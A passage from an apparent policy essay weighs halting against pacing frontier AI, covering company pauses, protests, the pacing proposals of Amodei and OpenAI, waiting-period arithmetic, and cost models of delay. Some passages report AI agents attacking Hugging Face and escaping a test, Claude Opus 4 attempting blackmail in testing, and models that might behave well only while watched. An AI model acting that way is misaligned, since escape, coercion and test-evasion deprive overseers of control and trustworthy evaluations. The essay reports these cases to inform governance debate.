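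Amodei has also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Safety research is exempt. The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, which stopping only pretraining would not. However, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches found no mention of anyone outside the company who would check that it waits the 14 days.

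Outside evaluators with the same access as an employee could do much of this checking. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before the report was published. An evaluator with that access could confirm when a run begins and what else the chips are doing in the meantime.

### Protests and hunger strikes

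In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop frontier development. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis only to state that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*).

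Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that neither company responded, and Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* says the strike failed to pause development. Hassabis backed a collective pause the following January, but nothing connects this to the strike.

Trazzi then organised marches, which drew nearly 200 people in March 2026 and about 400 in July. The July marchers asked the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing if all the others credibly did so. The companies did not answer directly, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). In September dozens of protesters called on employees to leave OpenAI and Anthropic and on governments to agree a treaty, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*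 (2026).

AI researchers were among more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November, and police arrested about four people after members of the group Stop AI blocked the entrance (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Elliot Callender, 22, then began another hunger strike there, which reached its tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Callender wants Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI and to spend its money lobbying for a treaty between the United States and China (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

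There is no public sign that any of these protests stopped or delayed a training run. OpenAI attributed its pauses to security incidents and Astra's abilities, and Amodei attributed Anthropic's to security and alignment work. Protests may still change what politicians and employees think, which is harder to observe.

Leading supporters of a halt reject violence against companies and their staff. Attacking people is wrong, and an attack on one company would not stop other developers. It would also damage the cooperation between researchers, companies and governments that a worldwide halt needs. The campaign group PauseAI also bars its members from taking part in civil disobedience.

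### Resignations and pressure from staff

Employees have more power over a training run than protesters do, because a company can't easily replace them. Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. If a large share of those at one company left together, its next run would probably be late. Similar departures at every company would come close to a halt.

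So far, people have mostly left AI companies one at a time. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. His departure made news around the world, but no company is known to have changed a training run because of it. In an interview with AFP, published by Boursorama as *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he said that only political action would slow the companies down.

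Resignations can also backfire. A worried employee who leaves can no longer argue against a dangerous run or tell the public about one, and the replacement may be less worried. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*, David Krueger doubted that the November protest would move many of those who stay at Anthropic, and he thought some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

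Staff have acted together at least once, in the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. As Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for preparation and did not yet call for a slower pace. They said publicly that a collective slowdown might be necessary, but did not threaten to stop work.

### Boycotts, lawsuits and investors

To stop a training run, a boycott would have to cost a company more than it expected to gain from its next model. Consumers would also have to avoid every leading developer, since switching from ChatGPT to Claude only moves money from one frontier laboratory to another. Supporters of a halt are divided on boycotts. A group called QuitGPT joined the March protest, while Coxon advises ordinary users to keep using chatbots because they are useful. No boycott is widely known to have delayed a training run.

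Lawsuits can force a company to change, but courts can act only against unlawful conduct, and training a powerful model is not unlawful in itself. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful, and the company went on building larger models. A court could in principle order one developer to stop a run, for example for breaking a safety law, but its rivals would be free to continue unless they had broken the law too.

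Investors mostly push in the opposite direction. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, worries that a stock market listing will increase the pressure on Anthropic to protect its lead. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day the six-week delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors have no obvious reason to accept a much longer stop unless competitors stop too.

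### A route to a halt or a substitute for one

People who see company action as a route to a general halt want each company to promise to stop if the others do. No company would have to stop alone under the promise Trazzi asks for, and he expects that "you get global coordination around a pause" once enough leaders have made it. This suits a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to stop as long as the others do too, but it achieves nothing if a single important company refuses. In June Tech Trenches described a similar offer by Anthropic as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always decline.

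*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes starting with something smaller than a general halt. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the danger, add precautions, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds. Versions of the scheme range from voluntary pausing, which depends on public pressure, to pausing required by law.

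The events of August 2026 were close to a trial of voluntary pauses. OpenAI paused some training after a test went wrong, and this became widely known, but public pressure was not enough to make Anthropic stop a run for the same reason. A rule binding both companies might have done so.

National rules could then be the next step towards an international halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international agreement. Companies that have already paused could make such rules easier to write, since they know which work is hard to stop and what monitoring costs.

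The opposite worry is that company action makes a halt seem unnecessary. Leahy and Gabe saw this happen in 2023, when politicians could point to company policies that promised to manage the danger while training continued. In an essay that rejects a pause, Amodei now presents Anthropic's delay as a first step towards pacing the whole industry. A politician could easily conclude from this that the companies are already managing the problem.

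Protesters who target a single company can also choose the wrong one. Several protests have targeted Anthropic, partly because it talks openly about the danger and may therefore listen. If protesters persuaded it to stop while OpenAI, Google and xAI continued, they would remove the developer most likely to support strict rules and gain a delay of at most a few months.

This worry was stronger when companies offered their own policies and governments had few alternatives to consider. By the end of November 2026, Amodei had written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and OpenAI had asked every frontier laboratory to promise never to build superintelligence if doing so meant losing control of it. Such statements make it harder for a government to argue that it can leave the matter to the companies. But OpenAI did not specify a limit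 or who would enforce it, and the law that Amodei wants would slow frontier development without halting it.

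## Would slowing down, or stopping only at danger signs, be enough?

Governments that reject an immediate halt could still pass laws that bind every frontier developer. These laws could limit how fast AI improves, or stop development only when a test finds a particular danger. OpenAI suggested an early version of the first approach in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which the leading developers would agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability.

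In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported slowing down, but neither wants to stop. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he saw little point in a pause in 2023. The models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for safety research, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

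He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development around the summer and OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face. In September he feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His September plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to start on voluntary standards without waiting for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

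In November he outlined a law with five parts. The details below come from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

- Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Public agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release.
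- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety standards at set thresholds before making their models more capable.

The last item is a capability checkpoint, which depends on what a model can do rather than on the computation used to train it. A regulator able to block training could in principle use checkpoints to stop the whole industry, but only if it judged that the companies had failed to meet the standard.

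Amodei rejects even a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states counts against a halt only if China doesn't comply with it. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The worry also applies to pacing. If the United States alone slowed down by a year or two, it could lose its whole lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hopes to protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips and preventing the theft and copying of American models. If that fails, pacing on the scale he wants would need China's agreement almost as much as a halt would.

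He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Many people could die because of a delay. That is a reason to accept some risk of extinction, but it doesn't show that a halt would fail to reduce that risk.

Amodei's case therefore depends mostly on his belief that developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain in the essay why he holds this belief, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

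### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, the biggest question in the debate about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei's waiting period is the most specific proposal for curbing it.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of its model, and each generation helps to build the next. It can produce about three generations a year. If it must wait 60 days before putting each new model to work on the next, the cycle takes 180 days, and it can produce only two. In general:

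generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build + days of waiting)

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait has a larger effect as AI gets faster at building new models. Even if AI could build its successor in an afternoon, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study each model before it helped build another. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so it could become a stop if the model looked dangerous.

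The table assumes that work on the next generation stops during the wait, but researchers could continue with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would delay it by 37 days if applied in the same way. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months, well short of the year or two Amodei wants.

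Those results depend on one model's assumptions about how much a slightly better AI speeds up research. If new AIs are far better researchers than old ones, losing access to them for 60 days would slow a company's research more.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a new model. If a company improved its system a little every week, each version might be only slightly more capable than the one before. The regulator could instead compare each version with the last one that had completed a wait. It would also have to stop companies from presenting ordinary AI research as safety work, which Anthropic exempts from its own 14-day rule.

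### Shared limits on capability

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit that none of them would cross until they had achieved a specific improvement in monitoring. They would then set another limit. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, so one improvement he has in mind is a successor to the programs that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

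He proposes basing these limits partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. When OpenAI moved to a model scoring about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate of improvement, 0.156 a year, reaching that range would take only five to six months.

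OpenAI's chief scientist writes that AI could produce an "avalanche" of better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, and that alignment research is unlikely to keep up. He urges industry limits on AI development but did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

Perplexity also misses gains from post-training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, so a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 could have allowed nearly all the progress of the next three years, including the first reasoning models. Developers train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

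Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the proposal into two principles on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The second would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, even if perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

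This goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect, since he doesn't propose limiting AI that developers have shown to be safe. But as Diario TI points out, Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between the laboratories, while Amodei relies on law.

OpenAI already does something similar voluntarily. It writes a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the work will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. But OpenAI judges its own safety cases, whereas under Miotti's plan a regulator would judge the developer's proof.

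### Does slowing down only postpone the danger?

Miotti and Krueger object that slowing down only postpones the danger, since developers would still be heading for superintelligence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks the only safe option is to stop the car. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that to 85.

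Delay can reduce the risk if people use the time well. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and researchers have a 30% chance each year of solving alignment if they haven't already. The chance that superintelligence arrives first is 0.7³, or 34%. Two extra years would lower it to 17%. The four extra months that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day wait would lower it only to about 30%. If the yearly chance of solving alignment is just 2%, two extra years would lower the chance that superintelligence arrives first only from 94% to 90%.

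These chances are invented, but they show why people disagree so sharply about pacing. Amodei thinks researchers are close enough for a year or two to matter. If Yudkowsky's figure of 30 years is closer to the truth, a short delay achieves almost nothing. Häggström's comparison works best if Yudkowsky is right, because it ignores anything the driver could do to see better while driving slowly.

### Stopping early or stopping late

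A conditional stop could last much longer than a waiting period, but it would begin only when a test found something dangerous. Barten objects that this brings the world close to disaster before halting. A test can find a dangerous ability only in a model that already has it. By then thieves might have copied the model, and the developer's staff would know how to make another. People who want an early halt prefer to stop while existing models are still harmless enough to leave running.

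Defenders of a late stop say that people could keep benefiting from better AI until the danger appeared, and that nobody would have to stop if it never did. Officials would also have better evidence. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules might be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he thought research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks, so he wanted companies to adopt rough rules quickly and improve them as they learned.

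A late stop may also be easier to agree on in advance. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett, a co-author of *Coordinated Pausing*, said his scheme was more realistic than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Companies could pause many times as they found new dangers, but only after a model failed a test. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can accept this, because they expect models to pass the tests.

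But that agreement might not survive a failed test. A company that signed because it never expected to stop would face a large loss and have a strong incentive to dispute the result. Anthropic dropped its promise of a conditional pause without ever having paused under it. Schuett didn't want the scheme to remain purely voluntary. He suggested that developers could use the same outside auditor and write the duty to pause into their contracts until governments were ready to require it.

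### Would the danger sign appear in time?

Stopping only at danger signs can work only if a model shows the danger while people can still control it. Someone must then recognise the sign, and the stop must take effect before a much more dangerous model exists.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some danger signs will appear early enough. The agents caused little economic damage, yet they alarmed Amodei enough that he called for slower development. Misbehaviour by many copies of a model is also hard to hide, because it leaves records on other people's computers.

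Sudden new abilities are harder to catch. Pachocki admits that developers may not be testing for the next ones today. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. A model that could do this might behave well until it left the laboratory, and its clean test results would falsely reassure people.

Developers can also recognise a danger sign and carry on. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from the spring of 2025. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found "concerning behavior", including extremely harmful actions such as attempted blackmail, and the company released the model with stricter security. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and also released the model.

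Neither model caused a catastrophe, so both decisions look defensible in hindsight. But each time a company passes a warning threshold and nothing terrible happens, it becomes harder to persuade people that the next warning is a reason to stop.

Recursive self-improvement may be the hardest danger sign to act on, because it arrives by degrees. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, and that Google has since released four frontier models. Amodei and Pachocki both want to avoid full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part, but there is no agreed earlier point at which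 everyone must stop.

Even a clear danger sign would be little use if governments responded too slowly. Suppose a sign appears 12 months before someone builds a model that nobody can control. Testers take two months to confirm it, and governments take eight to agree on a stop and pass the laws. They then need four more to register the world's large clusters, roughly the 120 days that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. The stop takes effect 14 months after the sign appeared, two months after the model is built.

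If pacing halved the speed of progress, the same sign would appear 24 months before the uncontrollable model, and the governments would have ten months to spare. A modest slowdown could therefore be much more useful as part of a plan to stop than on its own.

The response in 2026 was slower than in this example. By early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, neither the United States nor China had agreed to limit training. People have recognised some signs of danger, but an unprepared government would probably act on them too late. The case for stopping late is much stronger if governments do most of the work needed to stop beforehand.

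### Building the ability to stop first

The laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted governments to prepare the tools for a slowdown before deciding whether to use them. People who disagree about whether to stop can all support this. Barnett and Scher's "off switch" would also be prepared in advance, although they expect governments to need it for a long halt.

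Suppose the governments in the example above had already registered the chips, trained the inspectors and passed a law that let them stop training. Testers would still need two months to confirm the danger, but governments might then take one month to decide and a few days to act. Training would stop about nine months before the uncontrollable model appeared, instead of two months after.

When Anthropic called in June for the option of a pause, it gave few details but used treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Even if he is right, governments could build a mechanism for pausing without relying on Anthropic's sincerity.

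A plan to stop only at danger signs would also need a rule for what happens when officials can't agree. If companies may continue until a regulator blocks them, training goes on while officials hesitate. Requiring companies to stop at each checkpoint until the regulator lets them continue would reduce the danger of reacting late, but it would also make false alarms more damaging.

A regulator with this much power might itself be a danger. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that large companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Courts could review the regulator's decisions, and a law could limit its power to the largest developers. Amodei would also let American states pass stricter rules and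 would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so the regulator would not be the only check on AI companies.

The ability to halt training will not last indefinitely. Governments could set up the necessary controls now and wait for better evidence before using them, but they would need to keep extending those controls to smaller clusters as algorithms improved.

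## How can the effect of a halt be weighed against the alternatives?

People who think a halt would do most to prevent extinction may mean that the risk would fall furthest if governments achieved a worldwide halt and kept to it, or that a campaigner, donor or official can lower the risk most by working for one. The first claim could be true and the second false, because even a very effective measure does no good if nobody can bring it about. Barnett and Scher make the first claim when they call a halt "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction".

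### Comparing the effect of the same effort

The second claim is about leverage, the reduction in extinction risk that a given amount of effort can be expected to bring:

expected reduction = (added chance of success × fall in risk if it succeeds) − (added chance of backfire × rise in risk if it does)

A campaign for a halt gets credit only for how much it raises the chance of one. If it raises that chance from 5% to 6%, it gets credit for one percentage point.

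Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and a halt would cut it to 8%, a fall of 12 percentage points. If a certain amount of effort raises the chance of a halt by one point, it lowers the risk by 0.01 × 12 = 0.12 points on average. The same effort could instead go into pressing one company to stop, which would lower the risk by only one point if it succeeded. If the effort raises the chance of success by ten points, it lowers the risk by 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 points on average, slightly less than working for a halt.

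Now suppose the campaign for a halt also has a 1% chance of backfiring, for example by producing a partial halt that only careful developers obey, and that backfiring would raise the risk by three points. This lowers the campaign's expected reduction in risk by 0.03 points, to 0.09, so pressing the company is now better.

All these numbers are invented. The table changes one of them at a time, starting from the case without a backfire.

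| What changes | Working for a halt | Pressing one company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 points | 0.10 points |
| A 1% chance of a backfire that costs 3 points | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Effort adds only 0.1 points to the chance of a halt | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Effort adds 3 points to the chance of a halt | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| A halt cuts the risk to 14% instead of 8% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rivals cancel three-quarters of the benefit of the company's stop | 0.12 | 0.025 |
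| The risk is 50% and both actions cut it in the same proportions as before | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The last row is the most surprising. If each action removes a fixed share of the risk of extinction, then which action is better doesn't depend on whether that risk is 10% or 50%, a question people argue about fiercely. The size of the risk matters more for deciding how much to give up to reduce it.

The ranking depends most on how much a campaign raises the chance of a halt, because that number is the hardest to estimate. A halt can't lower a 20% risk by more than 20 points, and people who think it would help at all might guess anything from two points to nearly 20. Guesses about how much a campaign adds to the chance of a treaty between Washington and Beijing could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. With the backfire included, the two actions are equally good if the campaign adds 1.08 points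 to the chance of a halt, but nobody can estimate that increase well enough to tell 1.08 points from 0.5 or 3.

The comparison also leaves out other options. Suppose the same effort added three percentage points to the chance of a law that stopped training when danger signs appeared, and the law cut the risk by five points. The expected reduction would be 0.15 points, more than for either option already compared. Work on one option can also help another. For example, officials who learn to inspect data centres for a conditional stop make a full halt easier.

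The answer may also differ from person to person, since a diplomat might add far more to the chance of a treaty than a machine-learning researcher could. Carlsmith supports a large effort to restrain AI, but disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to give up nearly all technical work and campaign for restraint instead. One reason to agree with him is that the 12-point fall in the example disappears if nobody uses the halt for safety research.

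### How much a halt of a given length achieves

Suppose the risk is 20% if superintelligence arrives on its present schedule. Five of those 20 points come from dangers that no amount of research can remove. Research during a halt steadily reduces the other 15 at a rate of 10% a year:

risk after *t* years = 5% + 15% × e^(−0.1*t*)

Here *e* is about 2.718. After ten years, the formula gives 5 + 15 × 0.37, or about 10.5%.

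| Length of halt | Research continues at 10% a year | Research stalls after three years | Research proceeds at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 years | 16.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| 10 years | 10.5% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| 20 years | 7.0% | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| 30 years | 5.7% | 16.1% | 13.2% |

Even if research goes well, the halt would have to last 16 years to lower the risk to the 8% in the earlier example. A ten-year halt would lower it by 9.5 percentage points, so raising the probability of such a halt by one percentage point would lower the risk by 0.095 points. Pressing the company would then be slightly better than pressing for a halt, even without a backfire.

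If research stalls after three years, perhaps because researchers have learned all they can from existing models, the rest of the halt doesn't reduce the risk any further, and it stays at 16.1%. The risk is also 16.1% if the halt collapses after three years and development resumes smoothly. But if companies rush to use the chips they have stockpiled and this adds five percentage points, the risk rises to 21.1%, which is higher than if there had been no halt.

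An early collapse is quite possible. In Gan's two-country model, a joint pause stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, and a pause of that length would lower the risk in the table only to 17.8%. The pause can last about 25 months if both countries do safety research and can verify each other's work. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the countries have no reason to start a pause.

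A short delay achieves much more in Gan's other 2026 model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a laboratory that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and reach each level of ability no more than 12 months late. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, this development then needs only an eighth of that power instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. One version of this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

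In Gan's model, a short delay reduces risk greatly because safety research is very productive. If the laboratory used all its chips for safety research, it would halve the danger in 2.9 months. If research instead reduced the part of the risk it can remove by 10% a year, halving that part would take nearly seven years, almost 30 times as long. Gan fitted his figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he stresses that nobody has measured the true one. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. So the case for a short pause and the case for a halt lasting decades both depend on how productive safety research is.

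### What delay costs people now alive

None of these calculations counts the people who would die during a halt and whom a safe superintelligence could have saved.

*Guys I might be an e/acc* is a LessWrong user's rough estimate of whether a pause would save more lives than are lost during the delay (an "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, wants faster progress in AI). About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year pause means 600 million deaths before advanced AI arrives. If the pause cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it saves an expected 5% of 8 billion people, or 400 million, which is fewer than die during the delay. If it cuts the risk to 2%, it saves an expected 640 million, which is more.

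The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, works this out in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 years more.

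If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure shows a weakness of counting only years of life. The same calculation would justify building an AI that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept. In later versions of the model, Bostrom gives extra years less weight when someone already has many, and this makes longer delays worthwhile.

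He then asks how long people should wait if safety research is reducing the risk. With *p* as the risk at the start, *r* as the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ as a person's yearly chance of dying before and after superintelligence, the best delay is

years = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

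| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Delay is pointless if research doesn't reduce the risk, and it can be short if research reduces the risk quickly. The longest delays make sense when progress is somewhere in between. If a 20% risk is falling by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less.

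Bostrom shortens these delays a great deal by assuming that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today will die in old age, several decades from now, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that rate in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's model supports a halt of several years much more strongly than his table suggests.

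Better medicine during the halt would also reduce the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom calculates that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, people who waited 50 years would face a lower risk of dying than they would over ten years at today's death rates. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave AI for drug discovery legal, which might provide part of that benefit.

Bostrom prefers a late pause to an early one. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers can directly study a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, so he would move quickly to that point and then wait, usually for months or a few years. His plan assumes developers can safely contain such a system while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so a much more capable system might do damage before anyone decided to launch it.

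In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also accepts that people's interests differ, since a healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer than someone who is dying.

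### What delay costs future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had considered everyone who might ever live and reached a very different answer. Stars burn energy that could support enormous numbers of people if humanity had the technology to use it, so every year of delay in developing that technology prevents a vast number of possible lives. Extinction would prevent all of them, whereas a delay of ten million years would take up only 1% of the time available if civilisation could last a billion years. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

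The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that people born a million years from now count as much as people alive today, that new people fully make up for those who die during the delay, and that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. The civilisation that resumes development must also be as good as the one that stopped, which is hard to believe after even a thousand years of strict controls on research. Finally, the halt has to end, because on this view a permanent halt would lose most of what extinction would lose.

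Someone who accepts all this still shouldn't want to wait millions of years, because of other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Under the test in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than that year's other dangers lower it.

In the time model, the same test has very different results depending on whose interests count. The first two rows use Bostrom's assumption that success would let people live 1,400 more years.

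| Who counts | What a year of waiting costs | Best length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% of them die, as Bostrom assumes | None |
| People now alive | 0.8% of them die, as happens now | About 9 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | A 0.1% chance of some other existential catastrophe | About 28 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | A 0.5% chance of some other existential catastrophe | About 12 years |

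In the first year, research lowers the risk by about 1.4 percentage points. That doesn't outweigh the deaths of 2.5% of the people superintelligence might have saved, but it is 14 times a 0.1% chance of another catastrophe. So two people can agree on the risk from AI and on how fast research reduces it, yet disagree about whether to halt at all.

### What people would give up for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction against economic growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, people should keep using it as long as

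yearly growth ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life

He measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. With a 1% risk, 10 ÷ 1 is more than six, so people should continue, but with a 2% risk, 10 ÷ 2 is less than six, so they should stop at once.

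As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money, so even at a 1% risk a year they should eventually stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If it loses value slowly (what economists call log utility), they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, with a "risk aversion" of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

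Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

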